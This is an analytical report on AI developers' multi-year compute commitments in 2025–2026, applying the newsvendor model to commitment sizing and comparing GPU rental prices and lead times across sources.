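The $475 billion and $750 billion figures come from *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The smaller figure includes "at least" $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. That number equals the three hyperscalers' minimums, as they stood in October, plus the full $120.5 billion for SpaceX. But the SpaceX figure is a maximum, and either side can end the agreement long before Anthropic has spent it, so a true minimum would be much lower.

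Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, includes the TPU purchase that Anthropic leaves out of its own total. Forlini also dates the $417 billion of deals to 31 December 2025, but Anthropic had only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments on that day, so most of the deals must be later.

Adding the June purchase commitments ($265.6 billion), the unstarted leases ($321.4 billion) and the minimum obligations Anthropic took on after June (about $245 billion) gives about $832 billion, close to the $800 billion figure. Global Data Center Hub warns against simply adding these measures because they overlap. The official total was somewhat higher anyway, partly because Anthropic kept signing agreements. Its minimum obligation to Google alone rose by $6.8 billion in the week between the first filing and the first amendment.

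An outsider also cannot rebuild the total from the names in the prospectus. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, but Cape Fear Advisors found that commitment only in Akamai's own filings (*Adding it Up*, 2026).

### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI disclosed its largest commitments mainly in announcements that give round numbers and few terms. In January 2025 it launched Stargate, a plan with SoftBank and Oracle to spend $500 billion on US data centres over four years and reach 10 gigawatts of capacity. By September the partners had chosen sites for nearly 7 gigawatts.

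Oracle is to supply 4.5 gigawatts of Stargate's capacity. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that the contract was worth about $300 billion over roughly five years, starting in 2027. If all of that capacity ran for the full five years, OpenAI would pay about $13 billion a year for each gigawatt. That is very close to the rental price in the laboratory's example, so the reported sum is plausible.

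Within weeks, OpenAI also made deals with two other cloud providers. In October 2025 it agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft, which in return gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's new cloud business first. OpenAI then signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon, which the two companies expanded in February 2026 by $100 billion over eight years. As part of the expansion, OpenAI agreed to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity and Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon has a very similar arrangement with Anthropic.

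OpenAI also made deals directly with chip designers in autumn 2025. Nvidia signed a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of systems, Broadcom agreed to develop and supply 10 gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI, and AMD agreed to supply 6 gigawatts of GPUs. AMD also gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing, in stages, as the purchases went ahead and AMD's share price rose.

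These 26 gigawatts can't be added to the cloud capacity, because the chips have to be installed in a data center. If a gigawatt of AMD chips goes into an Oracle data center, the same gigawatt appears in both companies' announcements. Adding up all of OpenAI's announced deals therefore overstates how much compute it will get.

OpenAI has since revised several of the plans. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of commitments worth about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026, CNBC reported, the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. Much of the difference comes from the shorter period. If spread evenly, spending would fall from $175 billion a year to about $120 billion, a cut of roughly a third. But OpenAI's spending will start low and grow, so the real cut may have been smaller.

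OpenAI's letter of intent with Nvidia changed the most. Nvidia was to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt entered service. The companies had not turned this into a binding contract by February 2026, when Nvidia agreed to buy a $30 billion stake instead. In March, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Oracle had dropped a plan to expand the Abilene site. Oracle disputed the report and said its wider agreement with OpenAI was on track.

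OpenAI was running far less capacity than it had announced. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Capacity roughly tripled each year, but 1.9 gigawatts was still only a fifth of the Stargate target and 7% of the capacity in the three chip deals. Most of those chips were due to start arriving no earlier than the second half of 2026.

By late 2026 Anthropic had largely caught up with OpenAI in expected spending. It expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, about three quarters of the spending OpenAI had planned in February for roughly the same years. OpenAI's figure was a forecast, though, and may have included compute it had not contracted for.

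### Companies that build for themselves

Google and Meta own most of the data centres their AI teams use, so they plan mainly through annual capital budgets for buildings and equipment. They tell investors the range they expect to spend and revise it during the year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion in 2025. In February 2026 it said it expected to spend $175–185 billion that year, and it has since raised the figure. Meta spent about $72 billion in 2025, started 2026 with a range of $115–135 billion and by April had raised the upper end to $145 billion.

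Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Judged by capital spending alone, it would look like a minor company, because its suppliers own nearly everything it uses. When Google buys TPUs and rents them to Anthropic, the same machines count towards both Alphabet's capital budget and Anthropic's obligations.

A capital budget is easier to change than a contract with a minimum payment. If Google decides it needs less compute in 2028, it can delay a building it has not started without owing another company a penalty. It can also give the AI team's chips to its search or cloud business. Much of the near-term budget is harder to cut because the company has already ordered the chips and electrical equipment, and an owner still bears the loss if it builds too much.

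Budgets have grown so large that even these companies are seeking outside money. In June 2026 Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Meta financed its Hyperion campus in Louisiana through a $27 billion joint venture, 80% of which is held by funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl. Meta rents the campus for an initial four years and can then extend or leave. If it leaves within the first 16 years, it may have to compensate the investors for a fall in the property's value. Meta therefore has a shorter lease than most tenants of such a building would get, but this guarantee leaves it with much of the long-term risk.

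Developers that own data centres sometimes rent capacity too. In September 2025 Meta agreed to pay CoreWeave up to $14.2 billion for capacity through 2031. SpaceX, by contrast, rents capacity to others. Tully describes SpaceX's capital spending as "mushrooming", but a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied about a third of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A developer that owns its sites can rent out what it doesn't need if another company is short of compute at the time.

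### The main commitments compared

The Anthropic rows below use the terms Sean and Zinner took from the filing and its first amendment. The other rows use the companies' announcements, except that the Oracle contract's value and dates come from press reports. "Not announced" means the companies did not give that term when they announced the deal. Comparing sizes in dollars with sizes in gigawatts requires the conversions given earlier. The rows for OpenAI's chip deals overlap with those for its cloud deals.

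| Developer | Counterparty | Size | Start | End | Exit terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 | July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 | April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 | Mid-2033 | Serious breach by Microsoft, or block by block for undelivered capacity |
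| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2026 | 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice, after January or March 2027 |
| Anthropic | Google and others (TPU capacity) | Estimated $125–150 billion | 2028 | 2031 | Payment depends on delivery, price and conditions for installation |
| OpenAI | Oracle | About $300 billion; 4.5 GW | 2027 | About 2032 | Not announced |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | Signed October 2025 | Not announced | Not announced |
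| OpenAI | Amazon | $38 billion, then $100 billion more | November 2025 | About 2032 and 2034 | Not announced |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | At least 10 GW | Second half of 2026 | Not announced | Letter of intent only; Nvidia later bought a $30 billion stake instead of investing by the gigawatt |
| OpenAI | Broadcom | 10 GW | Second half of 2026 | End of 2029 | Not announced |
| OpenAI | AMD | 6 GW | Second half of 2026 | Not announced | Not announced; OpenAI's right to AMD shares depends partly on its purchases |
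| Meta | CoreWeave | Up to $14.2 billion | Signed September 2025 | 2031 | Not announced |
| Meta | Joint venture with Blue Owl funds | $27 billion campus | As buildings open | Four years, then extendable | Meta can leave when a term ends but may owe compensation |
| Google | Its own capital budget | $175–185 billion for 2026, since raised | Yearly | Yearly | Google can revise it at any time, apart from orders already placed |

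## How does a developer decide how much to commit?

A developer has to commit to most of its compute before it knows how much its customers will want. If it commits to too little, it must turn customers away or rent more at short notice for a higher price. If it commits to too much, it pays for machines it doesn't need. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a street seller who buys newspapers each morning and can't sell the leftovers the next day.

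### The newsvendor calculation

The best order depends on two costs. Cu is the cost of having one unit too few, which is the profit the seller misses. Co is the cost of having one unit too many, which is the purchase price minus whatever the seller can recover. To earn the most on average, the seller should keep adding units until

chance that demand falls below the commitment = Cu / (Cu + Co)

Suppose a unit of compute costs a developer 1 and earns 2 when customers use it. If customers don't need it, the developer can still recover 0.4, perhaps by renting it to another company. Cu is then 2 − 1 = 1, Co is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the ratio is 1/1.6, or 0.625.

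This is because the developer should add a unit only if its expected gain exceeds its expected loss. The developer gains 1 if the unit has a customer and loses 0.6 if it sits idle. If each outcome has a 50% chance, the developer gains 0.2 on average, so the unit is worth adding. Each further unit is less likely to have a customer. The developer should stop once the chance of idleness reaches 62.5%, where the expected gain (0.375 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.625 × 0.6).

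To turn the ratio into a quantity, the developer needs a demand forecast. A lognormal distribution suits demand that grows by percentages, because it makes demand as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it. If the distribution's spread, called sigma, is 0.5, about two thirds of outcomes fall between 0.61 and 1.65 times the median. The logarithm of demand follows a normal distribution, which reaches a cumulative probability of 62.5% at 0.319 standard deviations above its mean. The developer therefore commits to e^(0.5 × 0.319), or about 1.17, times median demand.

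Now suppose the developer can always buy extra units late, at a price of 1.5. If it is one unit short, it pays only an extra 0.5 instead of losing the sale, so the ratio falls to 0.5/1.1, or 0.45, and the best commitment falls to about 0.94 times the median.

So when accelerators can no longer be bought late, a developer with the same forecast should commit to about 24% more in advance. If all developers do this, they book capacity that late buyers would otherwise have found, and the shortage gets worse.

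### How a longer horizon widens the error

Sigma depends mostly on how far ahead the developer has to forecast demand. If one forecast has demand growing threefold a year and another has it growing tenfold, they differ by a factor of 3.3 after one year, 11 after two and 37 after three. The developer would need roughly three years to build its own site.

A developer's revenue can realistically grow tenfold in a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the company's revenue at $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025, The Decoder reports.

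Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, calls the range of possible outcomes a "cone of uncertainty". In a May 2026 interview, transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, he said that small changes in weekly or monthly growth lead to very different results. For example, growth of 4% a week multiplies demand by 7.7 in a year, and growth of 5% multiplies it by 12.6. After two years, the multiples are 59 and 160. Anthropic considers several outcomes in this range, one to two years ahead, and works backwards from them to decide what to buy.

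If a developer misjudges the growth rate by the same amount two years in a row, sigma doubles. The table shows how this changes the best commitment, as a multiple of median demand.

| Situation | Ratio | One year ahead (sigma 0.5) | Two years ahead (sigma 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No late units; idle units recover 0.4 | 0.625 | 1.17 | 1.38 |
| Late units cost 1.5; idle units recover 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
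| No late units; idle units recover nothing | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No late units; idle units recover 0.8 | 0.83 | 1.62 | 2.63 |

A longer horizon pushes the commitment further above the median when a shortage would cost more than a surplus, and further below it when a surplus would cost more.

### The case for caution

The formula maximises average profit, which suits a newspaper seller who makes the same choice every morning. A developer makes only a few very large choices, and one bad one can end the company. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025), Amodei described a "real dilemma" created by slow data-centre construction and uncertain revenue. He explained it more fully to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026.

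Amodei expected very powerful AI within a few years but was much less sure how soon it would bring in trillions of dollars. It might take one year, two, or possibly five. "If you're off by a couple years, that can be ruinous," he said of buying data centres.

His example began with revenue of $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. Tenfold annual growth would raise that to $100 billion after one year and $1 trillion after two. Anthropic could therefore order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027, or $5 trillion in total. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt."

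The example makes a small error look more dangerous than it usually would be, because in it Anthropic spends all its expected revenue on compute. Elsewhere in the interview, Amodei gave an illustration with revenue at one and a half times the compute bill. A company expecting $1 trillion of revenue would then buy about $667 billion of compute, which it could still cover if revenue were only $800 billion. A larger error would still be fatal, because fivefold growth instead of tenfold would bring revenue to only $250 billion.

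The newsvendor formula can include the risk of ruin as a higher cost of overbuying. If an idle unit in the first example costs 3 rather than 0.6, because overbuying might ruin the business, the ratio falls to 0.25 and the best commitment falls to 0.71 times the median. A developer with little cash should therefore commit less than a rich one with the same forecast.

Amodei said Anthropic had bought enough to benefit from very strong growth, though not from the full tenfold rate.

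### What spare compute is worth

A developer can use spare accelerators to train better models, whereas unsold newspapers are worthless the next day. In Amodei's illustration, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute and expects to use half to serve customers and half for research. Serving customers brings in $150 billion, so the company makes a $50 billion profit.

If customers need only half as much compute as expected, revenue falls to $75 billion and the company loses $25 billion, but it has $75 billion of compute for research. If customers instead need $70 billion of compute, revenue rises to $210 billion and profit to $110 billion, but only $30 billion of compute is left for research. A high profit can therefore mean that a developer bought too little compute, and a loss can mean that it bought more than its customers needed.

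Research compute has diminishing returns. Amodei said that raising research's share from 50% to 70% would make the model only slightly better, and that the money might do more elsewhere. So the recovery value of spare compute, 0.4 in the first example, should fall as the surplus grows.

A shortage can also delay research. Outsiders may notice when a developer limits customers' use, but they can't easily see which experiments it has postponed. Rao said Anthropic keeps a minimum amount of compute for developing models, even if that makes it harder to serve customers. It also lets its own staff use compute that could earn billions of dollars from customers, because their work speeds up research.

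### The case for buying early

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, thinks Anthropic was too careful about committing to compute. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he estimated that the company needed about 4 more gigawatts just to serve customers if revenue kept rising at its recent pace. OpenAI had signed with many suppliers, including some with little experience, while Anthropic had mostly relied on Google and Amazon. Because Anthropic now needed more compute quickly, he said, it would have to use lower-quality providers it had previously avoided.

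It would also have to pay more. The interviewer suggested a markup of 50%, either in the rent or in the share of revenue that a cloud company keeps when it sells Anthropic's models on its own machines, and Dylan Patel accepted that description. He added that a developer with a five-year contract keeps paying the old price even as better models make each chip more valuable, while a rival whose contract expires has to pay the new price, so early buyers have higher profit margins.

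His firm helps AI companies find chips, so it benefits when they worry about running short. But later events support much of his argument. In May, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, with 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts, from a direct competitor. Fortune (2026) reported that the deal let Anthropic double the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code for paying customers and stop tightening some customers' limits at busy times. Those limits were a result of having too little compute.

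Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter, 47% more than in the second. The same growth in the fourth quarter would bring revenue to an annual rate of almost exactly $100 billion, the figure in Amodei's tenfold case. The company had decided not to buy enough compute to cover that case in full.

The shortfall reduced Anthropic's margins. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of the $5.0 billion spent on short-term compute. Anthropic hasn't published how much more it paid for this compute than it would have under longer contracts. If the premium was 50%, the same capacity would have cost about $3.3 billion under longer contracts, and the quarter's $567 million operating loss would have been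 a profit of about $1.1 billion.

The decision may still have been right when Anthropic made it. A premium of $1.7 billion a quarter comes to less than $7 billion a year. Suppose Anthropic had instead spent $50 billion a year on enough compute for $100 billion of revenue, and its revenue had then only tripled, to $30 billion. Compute alone would have cost $20 billion more than its revenue that year. On these assumptions, paying extra at the last minute was a reasonable way to avoid the risk of a larger loss.

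Anthropic's caution doesn't seem to have left it with much less compute than OpenAI, either. In August, Dylan Patel wrote in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that he expected both companies to finish the year with more than 5 gigawatts, counting cloud capacity used to sell Anthropic's models.

The balance has since moved towards buying early. Dylan Patel said in August that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million a year per megawatt, against a compute cost of $10–15 million. If Anthropic could recover nothing from idle capacity, those figures would give a newsvendor ratio of 0.7 to 0.8 and, with a sigma of 0.5, a commitment of 1.3 to 1.5 times the median. Both are probably too high, because $50 million was the most Anthropic had earned and the next megawatt may bring in less. But a commitment above the median fits what Rao said in May, that Anthropic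 wanted to plan towards the top of its range of outcomes. Most of its largest commitments date from around then or later.

A developer can only buy early if suppliers believe it can pay. According to Dylan Patel, suppliers refused new deals with OpenAI for about four months because it didn't have the money, then changed their minds once it raised more. A developer using the formula might therefore arrive at a commitment that no supplier will accept.

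### Did OpenAI commit too much?

Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that some rivals seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet" and didn't understand the risks they were taking. He didn't name OpenAI, and he competes with the companies he was criticising, but OpenAI's recent results give his criticism some support.

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. According to The Next Web, OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. In August, Dylan Patel had thought it might start to make a profit that quarter. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports market talk that OpenAI had cut the target for its next funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

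In February, OpenAI planned to spend $600 billion on compute, an average of about $120 billion a year. If it needs two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute, as in the first example, it would need $240 billion a year in revenue, almost five times its November rate.

The figures suggest that OpenAI bought compute for faster growth than it had in the autumn, but it is too early to conclude that it overcommitted. Its third-quarter revenue was almost three times the figure a year earlier, and two slow months are too little evidence to judge a plan that runs to 2030. The figures also don't show that machines are idle. OpenAI may be training its next models on capacity that customers don't need, which would produce a loss of the kind in Amodei's illustration. Several of its largest deals have barely begun or can still change. Its Oracle contract, due to start in 2027, will be a harder test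 of whether it bought too much.

Anthropic has also become less cautious. Its obligations for late 2027 to 2030 average $117 billion a year. By the same rule, that would require about $234 billion of revenue a year, about three and a half times its third-quarter rate.

### Customers can leave while the obligations remain

Both companies promise to pay suppliers for years, but their own customers promise much less. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports, from Anthropic's filing, that about $13.1 billion of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, or 80%, came from business customers who pay by usage. Many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

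At the end of June, Anthropic had customer contracts for about $10.8 billion of revenue it had not yet earned. It owes about $70.7 billion, mostly for compute, in the year from October 2026 alone. Without further sales, the contracted revenue would cover about 15% of that year's obligations.

The gap can matter even if Anthropic keeps its customers. If a competitor cuts its prices, Anthropic may have to do the same, while its compute contracts will cost as much as before. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. This was small compared with the growth in use, but it would matter more if use stopped growing.

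Anthropic is trying to pass some of the risk to its customers. It offers lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend they can't cancel, which is essentially the bargain it makes with its own suppliers. But customers may hesitate to sign long contracts because another company's model could soon be better or cheaper.

Cash and credit give Anthropic time to adjust if revenue falls. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. If revenue stopped and Anthropic had no other expenses, that would cover its compute obligations for about 20 months. Revenue would probably fall more gradually, but some of the obligations last until 2045.

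### How developers limit the damage

Staged delivery lets a developer learn more about demand before it spends most of the money. Sean notes that even where Anthropic owes a minimum amount regardless of use, it pays only as the supplier delivers capacity. Anthropic Direct goes further by committing to buildings first and ordering most of the chips later.

The newsvendor formula shows why this is useful. Chips and related equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, so in the example a building without chips costs about 0.2 per unit. The developer loses that 0.2 if it never needs the building, and misses a profit of 1 if customers arrive and it has no building. The ratio is 1/1.2, so the developer should reserve buildings for about 1.62 times median demand. This works only if it can still get chips at the usual price when it wants them.

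Using several suppliers reduces the harm if one delivers late. Rao said Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs interchangeably for research, customers and its own staff. The software that makes this possible took years to write, so a new buyer couldn't copy the approach quickly. The protection is also limited, because all three kinds of chip need advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and a memory shortage could delay them all at once.

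Short exit clauses reduce what a developer pays for compute it turns out not to need. When Anthropic first rented from SpaceX in May 2026, it agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to the SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports the total. But once any initial period had ended, either company could leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic would owe only about $3.75 billion from the day it gave notice.

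More efficient models help a developer that has bought too little compute. Rao said each recent version of Anthropic's Opus model could do more work with the same compute, sometimes several times more. If a new model needs a third less compute for each task, the same machines can serve 50% more demand. But if the developer has bought too much, the improvement adds to the surplus unless lower costs attract more customers.

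A developer with a surplus can also rent its spare machines to someone else. In late 2026 it would probably have found a customer easily. Dylan Patel expected SpaceX to lease much of its new capacity to Anthropic and OpenAI, because they could earn more from it and so pay the highest price.

Subletting works well when one developer has lost customers to another, but badly when demand falls across the industry, because everyone then has machines to rent out. The developer in the last row of the table committed to 1.62 units because it expected to recover 0.8 on each idle one. If customers need only 0.6 units and idle units recover 0.8 as expected, it still makes a profit of about 0.40. At the same level of demand, it loses about 0.32 if the rental market has collapsed and idle units recover only 0.1.

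Money from suppliers lets a developer put off some payments and gives the supplier a reason to keep its customer in business, but it has a similar weakness. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon has offered Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon reaches agreed stages in delivering compute, so Anthropic can borrow at about the time its bills arrive. But the facility expires 30 months after the company lists its shares, long before Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon ends in 2036. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic could miss in an industry-wide slump.

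## How scarce are accelerators, how do we know, and will it last?

Scarcity makes it easier for a developer to rent out spare machines and harder for the laboratory to find them. In March 2026 it was almost impossible to rent an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time. By early December a buyer could book 20,000 GB300s, one of Nvidia's newest products, for February 2027, which is most of what the laboratory wanted. Some rents had also started to fall, but few machines were available immediately. However, most of the evidence comes from people who buy, sell or advise on compute.

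### From the first shortage to the second

The launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 started a rush for Nvidia's H100. During 2023 buyers waited 8 to 11 months for delivery, according to UBS analysts, and some renters paid as much as $8 an hour per chip. Then Nvidia's suppliers raised their output, and companies that had reserved too many H100s began offering the extras to others. UBS put the wait at three to four months by early 2024. By the end of that year several suppliers were advertising H100s for about $2 an hour.

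SemiAnalysis' index of one-year H100 contract prices rose 38%, from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, because demand grew faster than new supply. It had passed $2 by late January. Most people in the market had expected prices to keep falling, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, do the same work at a lower cost. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same price they had agreed two or three years earlier, although the chips were by then well behind the newest ones.

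SemiAnalysis builds the index by surveying more than 100 neoclouds, buyers and sellers every month. It reports the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so a few unusual deals have little effect, and it checks the answers against transaction records and deals it has helped arrange. Surveying is better than collecting prices from websites because most rentals happen under private contracts. The survey's main weakness is that few one-year contracts were available to cover. SemiAnalysis later said that the market for rentals under three years had barely traded for most of 2026 and that prices in it were badly distorted. Some survey answers may therefore have been opinions about a price at which almost nobody could rent.

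Other sources confirm that rents kept rising after March. CoreWeave told investors that it raised prices by about 25% across its GPU types in July, according to Cape Fear Advisors. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites data from Silicon Data, a company that tracks chip prices, showing that B200 rents rose between May and November by 28% on the spot market, 22% for one-year contracts and 14% for two-year contracts. Rents rose most for the shortest commitments, as one would expect if suppliers preferred long contracts and had little left to sell by the day.

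Another price tracker, Ornn, recorded a considerably faster rise. Its B200 rental price rose 40% in about three months, from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026).

### The falls of November 2026

Prices in Ornn's index of actual deals began to fall in the autumn. By late November, the B300 was down 24% from its mid-October peak, while the H200 was down 16% and the B200 about 9% from their early November peaks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports these figures and also says that SpaceX cut its asking price for chips in small Blackwell clusters from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12.

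Parekh says the new price is about what SpaceX's big customers already pay, so small renters no longer pay a premium for scarcity. Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the contracts supports this for Google, which it says pays about $11.46 per GPU-hour, but it puts Anthropic's price at only $5.27. Both companies can end their contracts on the same terms, so the difference may reflect the age of the chips they rent.

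SpaceX also began advertising about 50,000 H200s, which Anthropic had decided not to keep, at roughly $5 an hour each from early 2027. The market rate was $6.53, which 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* reports as the price of actual deals on 23 November. SpaceX's price is 23% lower, but it applies to a later date. Customers who rent an H200 in November get it during the shortage, while SpaceX's new customers will start when more of Nvidia's next generation is arriving.

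SpaceX had reasons to cut first. Most of its leases are short, so it has to find new tenants more often than a neocloud with five-year contracts, and it will want them before the new chips arrive. But rents fell at other companies too. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 dropped 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026).

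SemiAnalysis thinks three sources of new supply caused the fall. An Nvidia programme with partners such as Firmus and SharonAI is bringing more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years. That is more than 12 times the laboratory's 50 megawatts. SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts and plans to offer it on the short-term market without waiting for customers to sign. Another 300 megawatts or so needs new tenants after losing its overseas ones because of new US export rules.

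Elon Musk, replying to SemiAnalysis, said that rents are falling for clusters of under about 5,000 GPUs with modest networking but still rising strongly for large, well-connected ones. Musk rents out large clusters, so he benefits if customers believe this. He had made a similar statement in late November, and EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports his claim that SpaceX's average GPU rent was rising.

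Musk's attempt to rent compute supports part of the claim. He said SpaceX urgently wanted to rent GB300s to run its Grok model for users, so that it could keep its own Colossus 2 machines for training. He would consider only machines that were already switched on. A company can therefore lower the rent it charges and still be short of compute, if the capacity it is renting out is small, old or not ready until next year.

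Rental prices also moved in different directions in the week to 28 November. The B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour while the B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). H100 and H200 rents rose too. The B300 went from costing about 27% more than the B200 to costing 14% more, which looks more like the newest chip losing its premium than like a general collapse in prices.

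### Why these prices do not form one series

Of the rents quoted above, the $2.35 from March 2026 is for an H100 on a one-year contract, while the $6.53 from November is for an H200 with no contract length stated, so the two figures don't show that rents almost tripled. The table lists the main prices with the relevant details.

| Date | Chip | Price per chip-hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|
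| October 2025 | H100 | $1.70 | Survey of one-year contracts |
| March 2026 | H100 | $2.35 | Survey of one-year contracts |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100 | $2.74 | Index of neocloud deals |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100 | $3.53 | Median advertised price |
| 23 November 2026 | H200 | $6.53 | Actual deals |
| Late November 2026 | H200, from early 2027 | About $5 | SpaceX's asking price |
| 28 November 2026 | B200 | $9.52 | Implied rental price |
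| 28 November 2026 | B300 | $10.85 | Implied rental price |
| Before SpaceX's cut | Blackwell, small clusters | $15–15.50 | SpaceX's asking price |
| After SpaceX's cut | Blackwell, small clusters | $10–12 | SpaceX's asking price |

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it should cost somewhat more. It is unlikely to be worth 2.4 times as much, which is the gap between the October index and the November deals. Different contract lengths probably explain much of the gap, and the five weeks between the two dates may too.

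Asking prices also differ from the prices people pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives both for the same week in October, and the median advertised price was 29% higher. That median came from only 36 listings, so a few expensive suppliers could have raised it. Some listed machines may have been unavailable, or their owners may have accepted less from a customer who signed a longer contract.

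Contract length makes the largest difference to price. Cape Fear Advisors compared suppliers' disclosed prices per megawatt of capacity per year. The last column of the next table converts these prices using the 2,090 watts each GB200 needs, so it is only a rough guide for contracts that use other chips.

| Commitment | Contract | Price per megawatt-year | Rough price per GB200-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
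| Three to six months | CoreWeave's short contracts, third quarter of 2026 | About $40 million | $9.50 |
| Three years | Recent contracts at IREN, a neocloud | Over $20 million | Over $4.80 |
| Five years | Nvidia renting from IREN | $18.2–18.7 million | $4.30–4.50 |
| Average contract | Nscale | $13.45 million | $3.20 |
| Five years | Microsoft renting from IREN | $9.7 million | $2.30 |

At these rates, 50 megawatts would cost the laboratory about $2 billion a year on a short contract or $485 million on Microsoft's terms. But the laboratory couldn't simply choose Microsoft's terms. Microsoft signed in November 2025, before most of the price rise, and its credit lets IREN borrow at about 7%, compared with 9% for deployments where the customer's credit is weaker. CoreWeave doesn't say whether its megawatts include cooling, so the true gap may be wider or narrower than the table shows.

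The safest comparison tracks one chip at one contract length in one index. Silicon Data's B200 figures do this and suggest that rents rose by 14% to 28% between May and November. SemiAnalysis' H100 index does the same for the winter before, and neither source supports a tripling of rents.

### Evidence other than rents

If suppliers keep their prices fixed and run out of machines, rents may not reflect the shortage, so reports of sold-out suppliers are useful. SemiAnalysis could not find 64 H100s at half the companies it asked, which is hard to explain without a real shortage. But "sold out" can mean that a supplier has nothing for that customer on those terms. SemiAnalysis writes that neoclouds were taking their time to assemble the best set of customers for each cluster, which suggests that some had machines coming and were waiting for longer contracts. Some renters had also sublet parts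 of their clusters, and a search that asked only suppliers would miss that capacity.

Quoted lead times vary even more. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) cites interviews with companies that install Nvidia systems. One expected 12 to 16 weeks from Dell or MSI, while Supermicro could ship certain models in about two weeks because it had risked buying stock in advance. A director at another firm told business customers to expect to wait 8 to 12 months. These quotes could all be honest, because they describe different products, and a supplier that lacks one type of memory may quote months for a server that is otherwise finished. Lead times are most informative when the same supplier's quote for the same product changes, as happened with the H100 in early 2024.

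Cloud companies often tell investors that they could sell more if they had more capacity. They know better than anyone which customers they have turned away, but they also have a reason to exaggerate, because a shortage excuses slow growth and helps justify a bigger capital budget. Microsoft's warnings seem to have been sincere. In January 2025 its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expected capacity to roughly match demand by the middle of that year, which a company trying to exaggerate the shortage would be unlikely to say. Her forecasts are less useful for predicting when a shortage will end. By October 2025 she expected this one to last until at least June 2026, so Microsoft had been wrong by at least a year despite having full access to its own orders and building plans.

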